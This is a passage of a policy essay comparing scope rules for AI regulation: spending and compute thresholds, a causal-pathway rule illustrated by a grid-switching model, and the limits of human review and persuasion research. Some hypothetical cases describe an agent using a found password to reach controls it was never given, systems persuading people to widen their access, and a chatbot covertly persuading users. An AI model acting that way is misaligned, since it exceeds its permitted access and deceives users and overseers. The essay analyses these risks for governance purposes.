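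Critics also disliked the draft's rules for outside evaluators, who would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Anthropic admitted to lawmakers that the wording on preemption (overriding other laws) was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That promise does not address the complaint about how hard it would be to block a model.

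### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a company-based law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities, or plans to spend that much in the current year. It would cover the invented company as soon as the company set its budget, before the model was trained and regardless of the model's later test scores.

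They argue that some of the most serious dangers are not properties of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews safety. It might run hundreds of small models together, each well below any compute threshold. Or it might own a very capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. A rule applied to each model separately could fail to cover the danger of using the two together.

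A company-based rule also spares lawmakers from defining what counts as a new model. Developers often fine-tune a model, combine it with others or give it new tools, and a law that requires a report on every new model has to specify which of these changes produce one. A law that covers the company can require it to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems.

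Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Drug regulators can approve drugs one at a time because drugs take years to develop, and a drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. They think an AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer has to keep watching for them. The comparison works less well for open-weight models, because the developer has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. In that respect, the model is more like a drug.

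A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, and it includes development spending however a company accounts for it.

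Small teams that distil dangerous models are a harder problem for both a spending test and Anthropic's proposal. For example, 30 people could copy the invented model's hacking ability into a smaller one for $5 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They consider strict limits on using and possessing such models, but worry that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They also say the leading companies would still need rules of their own, because some risks would be new or greater at the frontier.

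The strength of that reply depends on how long it takes a small team to reproduce what a leading company has done. If it takes several years, governments can prepare using what the leading companies disclose, but a few months would leave them little time to act. Even if the compute needed falls much more slowly than sixtyfold a year, the gap could be uncomfortably short.

### What brings a company into the federal bills

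The FRONTIER Act combines compute with company size. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each level adds duties to those of the level below. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill's requirements as based on the size of the developer.

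The FRONTIER Act still applies a compute threshold first, so a company could spend $20 billion on AI and stay outside the Act if all its models were below 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models, which would leave out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a compute trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, but they note that it keeps some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

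The bill also makes those weaknesses hard to fix. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider more efficient training methods, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier" models and laboratories but gives no figure for compute, spending or harm. The Act's emergency powers would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

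By contrast, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act lists several specific triggers. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*, the bill would cover a company if its model performed well enough to pose serious risks, had more than 10 million monthly users, had more than 10 million monthly downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The table applies these proposals, along with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording and the conditions in Anthropic's June framework, to the invented company's model and to the cheap copy. It assumes neither developer has trained any other model.

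| Proposal | What brings a developer into scope | Invented company | Team of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion a year on general AI research | In | Out |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending for heavier duties | Out | Out |
| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year | In | Out |
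| SAFE AI Act outline | "Frontier" AI, with no figure announced | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Risky performance, users, downloads or 10²⁶ operations | Depends on performance and popularity | Depends on performance and popularity |

Only the last of these has a trigger that could clearly cover the team of 30 because of what its model can do. But somebody would first have to discover that the model was dangerous, and if the team did not test it, regulators might learn of its abilities only after somebody had used them. The download trigger could cover the team sooner if the team released the model openly and it became popular. The bill mainly requires developers to disclose training data sources, safety-test results and known risks, so covering a popular but harmless model by mistake would burden its developer much less than a licensing requirement would.

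## Scope by causal pathway: definitions and hard cases

A causal-pathway rule covers an AI system based on how its outputs lead to real-world effects. For example, a legislature could require independent inspection of any AI system that moves heavy machinery without a person approving each movement, regardless of who trained the model or how much compute they used.

To apply such a rule, a regulator needs classes that do not overlap. It can sort events by asking what carries out the last step before the event, and whether a person can refuse that step. The regulator goes down this list and stops at the first description that fits:

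1. A person carries out the last step after reading or hearing the output. This is a human-mediated effect.
2. A physical device carries it out, and nobody can refuse that particular action beforehand. This is direct actuation.
3. Software carries out the model's request in any other way. This is a tool call. A payment is a tool call whether or not somebody approves it, and so is a command to a physical device that waits for approval.

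A person can refuse an action if they see it beforehand and it will not go ahead without their consent. An emergency stop does not meet this test, because somebody has to notice the trouble and reach the button in time. An automatic check that blocks some commands does not meet it either. Whether approvers think about what they approve is a separate problem.

The classes apply to events, so one product can fall into several. When a shopping assistant recommends a tent, the effect is human-mediated if the customer buys the tent herself, but it comes through a tool call if the assistant places the order. A law could cover the whole product if any of the product's outputs takes a path listed in the law.

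### One model on the power grid

An electricity distribution operator runs the local lines that carry power from the national grid to homes. When a storm brings down a line, its engineers open circuit breakers to cut off the damaged stretch, then close others to supply the surrounding streets by another route. Suppose the operator licenses an AI model that reads the sensors and works out which breakers to switch. It could install the model in three ways:

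- (a) The model's advice appears on a screen, and an engineer does the switching herself or ignores the advice.
- (b) The model sends a switching command to the control software, which operates the breaker only after an engineer approves.
- (c) The model sends the same command, and the breaker opens or closes at once.

| | (a) Advice | (b) Commands after approval | (c) Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
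| What carries out the last step | Engineer | Control software | Breaker |
| Can a person refuse each action? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class | Human-mediated effect | Tool call | Direct actuation |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Model's score on 100 switching problems | 94 | 94 | 94 |

The developer finished training the model before the operator chose an installation, so the training compute and test score are the same for all three. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ covers all three installations, and one of 10²⁶ covers none. A capability threshold based on the model's test score also covers either all three or none.

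The installations still differ in how dangerous a mistake is. Suppose a repair crew is working on a line, and the model wrongly concludes that the line is clear and chooses to restore power. In (a) and (b), an engineer who knows about the crew can keep the power off. In (c), the line goes live unless the crew has locked the breaker open by hand.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues describe this difference as one between absolute capabilities, which are everything a system could do if given the right connections, and contextual capabilities, which are what it can do with the connections it has now. They call the connections affordances, and internet access is one example. Going from (a) to (c) gives the model a new affordance, which increases its contextual capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues recommend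 more auditing as either absolute capabilities or affordances increase.

### Grading cases within a class

Direct actuation includes robot vacuum cleaners as well as circuit breakers, so a law that treated the whole class alike would be far too broad. Legislators can grade cases by how fast the system acts, whether anyone can reverse the result, how much the system is allowed to do, and how many people it affects.

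Some of these features limit each other. Suppose the model in (c) misreads a sensor and starts opening breakers that should stay closed, one every 20 seconds, and an engineer notices after five minutes. By then it has opened 15 breakers, and if each supplies 800 homes, 12,000 homes have lost power. If the model had permission to operate only the four breakers at one substation, it could have cut off at most 3,200 homes, however fast it worked.

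Reversibility depends on the action more than on the device. An engineer can undo an unnecessary power cut by closing the breaker again, but a single command to close the same breaker while someone is repairing the line could kill them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes similar grading for the permissions that companies give to agents. An agent could have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, while in healthcare or critical infrastructure its permissions would have to adapt to the risk. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task and checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems. On a power grid, for example, the loss of one line can overload its neighbours.

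A law could combine the class and the grade by covering direct actuation where one fault could affect more than, say, 1,000 people before anybody could intervene. This requires a much easier estimate than a risk threshold does. A grid operator knows how many breakers the model can reach and how many homes each supplies, whereas nobody knows how many criminal groups would misuse a model.

### Use, autonomy and conduct

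All three installations do the same job in the same industry, so a use rule covering AI in electricity supply would treat them alike. A use rule can also cover harms that a pathway rule would rank low. Software that scores job applicants has only a human-mediated effect if a manager reads the scores and decides whom to hire, but it can still lead the manager to discriminate.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) argues for basing rules on applications and consequences, because companies can get around a technical definition by changing technique. For example, when the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. A pathway rule depends on how someone has connected a system to the world, which is more closely related to its consequences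 than a model's compute is. But companies could get around this kind of rule too, for instance by adding a person who approves everything.

Autonomy rules depend on how much supervision a system has. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts AI agents into five levels by how broad their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and what tools they can use. Users would remain liable for most harm at the lower levels, and developers would take on more of the liability at the highest level.

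Autonomy and causal pathway often go together, but not always. An agent that works unsupervised for three days and then gives a person a report is highly autonomous, yet its effect is human-mediated. A simple controller that opens a breaker whenever the current passes a fixed limit makes hardly any choices, but nobody approves its actions. The autonomy scale captures something important about the agent, which may have made hundreds of choices that the report's reader never sees. However, Interface acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to measure autonomy levels. An inspector can usually tell whether a breaker waits for approval by checking how the operator has configured the control software.

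Conduct rules depend on what a person did, whatever technology they used. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 newsletter post, favours this approach on the grounds that theft is theft and fraud is fraud. It contrasts this with the EU's ban on AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had just shown GPT-4o guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. According to the post, there is no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing this, since people may lawfully guess each other's moods.

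Under a conduct rule, whoever carelessly endangered the repair crew would be liable in all three installations. In (a) and (b) that could be the engineer on duty. In (c) nobody did anything on the day, so a court would have to examine the decision to install the system that way. One writer the post criticised replied in the comments that conduct rules have little to do with the case for using compute thresholds to choose which laboratories to oversee. That is a fair objection, because a regulator that wants to inspect systems before anyone is hurt has no conduct to judge yet.

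### Hard cases

Suppose the engineer in (a) asks the model for a script that moves load between two lines every evening, then installs it. Nothing happens to the grid until she acts, so the installation is a human-mediated effect. From then on, the script operates breakers without anyone approving it, much as the model does in (c). The script contains no AI model, so a law limited to AI systems might not cover it, but a law extended to all code written by AI would cover a huge amount of ordinary software.

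A narrower solution is to treat the script as an automatic controller and apply whatever rules the industry already has for controllers written by people. This works if the engineer makes a real decision to install the script. If the model wrote a new script every morning and she ran it unread, she would be authorising a day of switching with no chance to refuse any particular action. The regulator should treat that arrangement as direct actuation.

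The operator could also use one model to write a switching plan and another to carry it out by operating the breakers. The first model only gives advice, but that advice goes to another model rather than to a person who might refuse it. The regulator should therefore follow the output until it reaches a person, a device or ordinary software, and classify the models together by what happens there. Otherwise a company could escape the rule by adding a second model.

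*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) similarly proposes putting the actions of cooperating agents into one graph and judging them together, but it offers no solution for agents that combine by chance. If the models belong to different companies, the company that connected them is the natural one to regulate, since a firm that sells weather forecasts, for example, may not know that a customer's model acts on them.

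*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that every handover preserve a record linking whoever finally carries out an instruction to the person or institution that gave it. It also recommends that agents pass on no more authority than that person or institution meant to grant. Both recommendations extend to agents that hire people through online marketplaces. If an agent paid somebody to throw a switch, the effect would be human-mediated, but the worker might not know what the switch controlled.

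An operator could also get approval for (a) and later turn it into (c) by changing a setting. This involves no training of a new model, so it would not trigger a compute threshold. Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of every proposed change to a system's affordances, including new tools, wider distribution and weaker guardrails. This would be a heavy burden for companies that add tools every week. A pathway rule could require a new review only when a system moves into another class or exceeds limits the operator has filed, for instance by going from four breakers to 400.

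A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that certification will fail because nobody can predict what a system will do with tools created after the regulator approved it. It recommends continuous evaluation of systems in use. With a duty to report new connections, the regulator would at least know where to look.

Some of the widest permissions belong to systems the public never uses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a developer may let its own systems edit experimental code and start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. A rule that applies only at public release misses these systems. They make tool calls, so a pathway rule would cover them from the day the developer connected them to those tools.

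An agent may also obtain access that nobody gave it. Suppose the adviser in (a) can read maintenance notes, finds a password in one of them, and logs into the control software. The operator installed a system with only human-mediated effects, and that system is now operating breakers. If coverage depends on how the operator set the system up, the law does not cover this case.

A law could instead consider what access the system could gain. Sharkey and colleagues use the term reachable capabilities for what a system can do with its present connections and any others it could obtain from there. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find a calculator. A law based on reachable capabilities would cover the adviser, but it might also cover almost every capable model on a network. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a capable enough system could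 persuade people to give it more access, as do Stix and colleagues. For the most capable models, then, a pathway rule also needs some measure of capability.

For other systems, a law could require the operator to show that the adviser cannot reach the controls before the adviser qualifies for lighter treatment. Running the adviser on a network with no link to the breakers would make the stolen password useless, and an inspector could check the separation. The adviser could still persuade an engineer to connect it to the breakers.

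### Who has proposed something like it

No one appears to have proposed or enacted these three classes as a general scope rule for AI, though several proposals use part of the idea.

Osogami's proposal is the closest. He would regulate agents by how many actions they take without consulting a person, regardless of how developers built them. If experience shows that sequences of up to nine actions carry very little risk, an agent may take ten in a row before it has to consult someone. The count could exclude internal reasoning and include only actions that affect the outside world, such as requests to other software and movements of physical devices. Developers or deployers would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence supports the limit. In (c), this would limit how many breakers the model could switch before consulting a person.

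He is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and he assumes that developers have already excluded any single action that is dangerous in normal conditions. The accident with the repair crew takes only one command, which is harmless on most days. Developers would also define what counts as one action, so they could count a command that operates ten breakers as a single action.

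Sharkey and colleagues start from a system's effects and work back through its affordances, capabilities and training. They list possible interfaces, including robots, software, other models and people looking at monitors. But their framework is for deciding what to audit in systems that could cause catastrophes, and whether it covers a system does not depend on the kind of interface.

Other scholars want the law to look at context. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that small Fiats driven by teenagers at 90 miles an hour are more dangerous than large Ford pickups driven carefully through a city at 10. But their test is whether a model's training data suits its intended use. That would help an inspector check whether the grid model had learned from networks like this operator's, but the answer would be the same for (a), (b) and (c).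 *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) would divide applications into a high-risk tier, where people must be able to intervene, and a low-risk tier left to users. Under that scheme, an application's use would determine which pathways the law allows.

Another approach puts the duties on the companies an agent has to deal with. Broughel, in a newsletter post, describes an essay by Cowen and Pearson about agents that no person controls. Such an agent still has to buy computing power and move money, so the law could bind the companies that provide these services. This suits tool calls, because a bank can refuse a payment. It would do little about (a), where the model's effect depends only on the engineer's attention.

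Recent American bills come closer to regulating what agents can do. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, described a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, after agents took unauthorised actions during tests in several incidents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, describes federal standards, issued as guidance, that would help organisations keep an inventory of their agents and revoke any agent's access at any time.

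Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would apply to consumer-facing programs that plan, take actions and use tools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be limited in scope and revocable by the user. An agent that books flights could qualify, but the grid model would not, because it does not act for a consumer on a platform. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority.

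EU legislators finished the AI Act before agents came into wide use, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think the Act faces significant obstacles in governing them. Britain has enacted something close to a pathway rule for self-driving vehicles. Interface explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer, not the person in the car, is criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The authorities must also approve such a vehicle before anyone uses it on the road.

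## When a person stands between the output and the effect

In the first grid installation, the model displays advice and an engineer decides whether to follow it. Many people would expect lighter rules for that system than for one that operates the breakers itself. The argument for lighter rules has three premises:

- **Refusal.** The person who receives the output can decline to act on it, so a mistake by the system need not cause any harm.
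- **Responsibility.** If the person acts on the output and injures somebody, courts already know how to hold that person, or an employer, liable.
- **Speech.** The output is something to read or hear, and governments should be slower to restrict that than to restrict machinery.

The premises don't always apply together. A loan officer can refuse to follow a credit score, and an applicant can sue the lender, but the score is a number one company sends to another, which has little in common with public debate. A chatbot's opinion on taxes is much more like speech, but a voter can't be sued for believing it.

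### How often the person catches a mistake

The refusal premise requires that people notice bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In many offices, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. A loan officer might accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it.

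Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by counting the cases in which someone gave the right answer first and then changed it after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, credits this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and co-authors. It also reports that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

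Even experts can follow a tool too closely or go back to ignoring it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back. When people ignore a tool, they also lose its good advice.

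It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person reviewing a computer's recommendations catches its mistakes. Suppose a computer recommends approving or rejecting each of 1,000 loan applications, and a loan officer overturns 20 of the recommendations, all of them wrong. The computer may have made only those 20 mistakes, or it may have made 100, in which case 80 applicants got the wrong decision. The officer agrees with the computer 98% of the time in both cases. A regulator could distinguish them by adding some applications with recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the officer corrects.

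Lenders could also make the officer decide before seeing the recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, although people preferred and trusted the designs that did not force them to decide first. Deciding first also takes the officer time, which the lender probably bought the software to save. The paper cites Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. Human review may still be useful, but lawmakers who assume somebody is checking will often be wrong.

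### How three laws test the human step

Lawmakers and courts have already had to decide when a person's involvement justifies lighter treatment. European data protection law, American medical-device law and California's privacy rules each use a different test.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as the Court of Justice of the EU applied it in 2023, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

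In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court dealt with a version of the argument that a company can avoid all this by having an employee make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and gives the score to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

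The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were concerned that applicants would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court refused to treat the score as merely preparatory, whereas the EU AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision.

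Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A credit agency's obligations therefore depend partly on its customers. If one bank follows the score almost automatically and another treats it as a minor factor, the same applicant's score may be a decision at the first bank but not at the second. High agreement between loan officers and the score could also mean that the score is accurate, as in the loan example. That ambiguity matters less here because one purpose of Article 22 is to let applicants contest the result, which they may need to do however carefully the officer reviewed the score.

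American medical-device law applies its test to the product. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
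3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its final, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), replaced one issued on 6 January. Under the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations are easier to follow for software that matches a patient's record to a published guideline than for a large neural network, whose developer may not be able to explain why it recommended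 one treatment over another.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours stays under FDA oversight. The guidance also cites automation bias, which it says increases with urgency. Research on time pressure is more mixed, but the point about having no time to check doesn't depend on it.

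The reader's expertise matters too. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device, though the FDA's policy is not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The same list of treatment options could therefore be exempt when a doctor reads it but regulated as a device when a patient does. In both cases a person decides whether to act on the list, but a patient usually knows too little to spot bad advice.

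California first proposed a much wider rule than it adopted. The October 2024 *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) would have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the definition of human involvement quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

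The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the agency wanted to focus on higher-risk uses and simplify the rules for businesses, and that it may revisit the definition. The rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. The agency removed insurance and criminal justice from an earlier list. People will be able to opt out of many such decisions and ask how the technology reached a result. The agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* gives 1 January 2026 as the regulations' effective date, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

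| Law | What the test depends on | Who can know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the final decision-maker relies on the output | The lender, after handling many applications |
| US exemption for clinical software | Whether the product gives a clinician the information and time to check its advice | The software's maker, before selling it |
| California's rules | Whether the reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | The business that employs the reviewer |

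Suppose a loan officer reads each credit score and the rest of the file, and has full authority to overrule the score but almost never does. California would count this as human involvement, so its rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply to the lender. In the EU, the credit agency's score would probably count as an automated decision if low scores lead to refusals in almost all cases. An employee who approves everything without looking doesn't count as human involvement under California's test, but this is less clear from the wording of Article 22 alone. The FDA's test is the easiest to apply in advance, because officials can examine the product and its labelling, but it doesn't show whether doctors use the information. None of the three tests measures how many mistakes the person catches.

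### Who answers for the harm

Artzt and deVadoss explain in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* why a human step is useful to courts. Rules on negligence, consent and liability assume that a person did something, and an organisation can explain what happened by pointing to the person who approved it. When an AI agent carries out the decisive step alone, it is harder to establish who exercised judgment and who had the authority to. This supports the responsibility premise, since a court can begin its inquiry with a human decision.

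But Artzt and deVadoss also think that a nominal right to intervene is not enough. The person needs the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. Suppose a lender gives its officer 40 seconds for each application, or 720 applications in an eight-hour day. The officer may only have time to glance at the score. If one of those decisions is unlawful, blaming the officer would achieve little, because the lender chose the pace. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that a person can stay formally responsible for a decision while the system shapes the judgment behind it. A law that gives lighter treatment to systems with a human reviewer should therefore put the liability on the organisation that set up the review.

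Responsibility works best when an identifiable person harms somebody who knows about it and can be compensated in money. A doctor who follows bad advice from software has a licence to lose and usually has insurance. A patient who follows the same advice at home and becomes ill is both the person who acted and the victim, and can sue only the developer or deployer. Responsibility works worst when a system influences many people slightly, because none of them has individually done anything wrong.

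### Advice as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. These limits can matter even if a chatbot has no rights, because its users have an interest in reading what it writes and its developer may have an interest in publishing it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's trained parameters are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

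The premise is much weaker when the output is a score or an instruction to an employee. Governments already punish fraud and license doctors, even though fraudsters and doctors do much of their work by talking. The premise is strongest for chatbots that discuss politics, where a rule about what a system may write could easily become a rule about which opinions people may read.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge arguments for themselves when talking with AI, an ability that defenders of free debate often say listeners have. In four experiments, 6,923 people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 debaters who had reached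 at least the semifinals of a major international competition, even though the debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

The advantage also extended to donations. Participants talked to an AI system or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

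AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. Participants could reject what they read, but they didn't reject false claims in particular.

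The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation. Among those the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. One group used a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

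Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimate that, in a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would shift support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

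This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because Velez and his co-authors estimate that the effect on people who did receive a persuasive conversation was 0.068 standard deviations, under a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden argument took up 54 words of the conversation, against 212 in the open one. Users also noticed, and were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

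The two studies are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what AI can do in a long argument with someone, and Velez and colleagues measured how often such arguments happen. A capability test based on Hackenburg's kind of experiment would rate a persuasive model as dangerous regardless of how its deployer used it. Velez's kind of experiment suggests that the deployer's choices matter a great deal, including how many people use the chatbot and whether it brings up politics unprompted.

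A chatbot that shifted opinion by only one percentage point among 10 million voters would still move 100,000 votes. The effect in a real election may be smaller, because Velez and his co-authors paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily. But a determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot than their restrained one. Velez and his co-authors point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by comparing answers to the same questions over time. A legislature could require large chatbot companies to allow such audits without deciding which opinions the chatbots may express.

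### Readers who want to do harm

All three premises fail if a system can give one reader the expert knowledge needed to kill thousands of people. Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot that could provide real help with a weapon capable of this. If only one in 10 million would use the help, that is still five people, and everyone else's refusal would protect nobody. In the loan office, an officer who catches nine mistakes in ten prevents nine-tenths of the harm, so the protection depends roughly on how careful the average officer is, whereas the danger from a weapon depends on the few readers who want to use it.

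Responsibility doesn't help much either. Courts could punish an attacker who survived, but only after the deaths, and some attackers would not expect to survive. The speech premise is slightly stronger, because the same explanation of a disease might help a student and a murderer, and a ban on discussing biology would be absurd. Even so, detailed personal help with a mass killing is very different from public debate.

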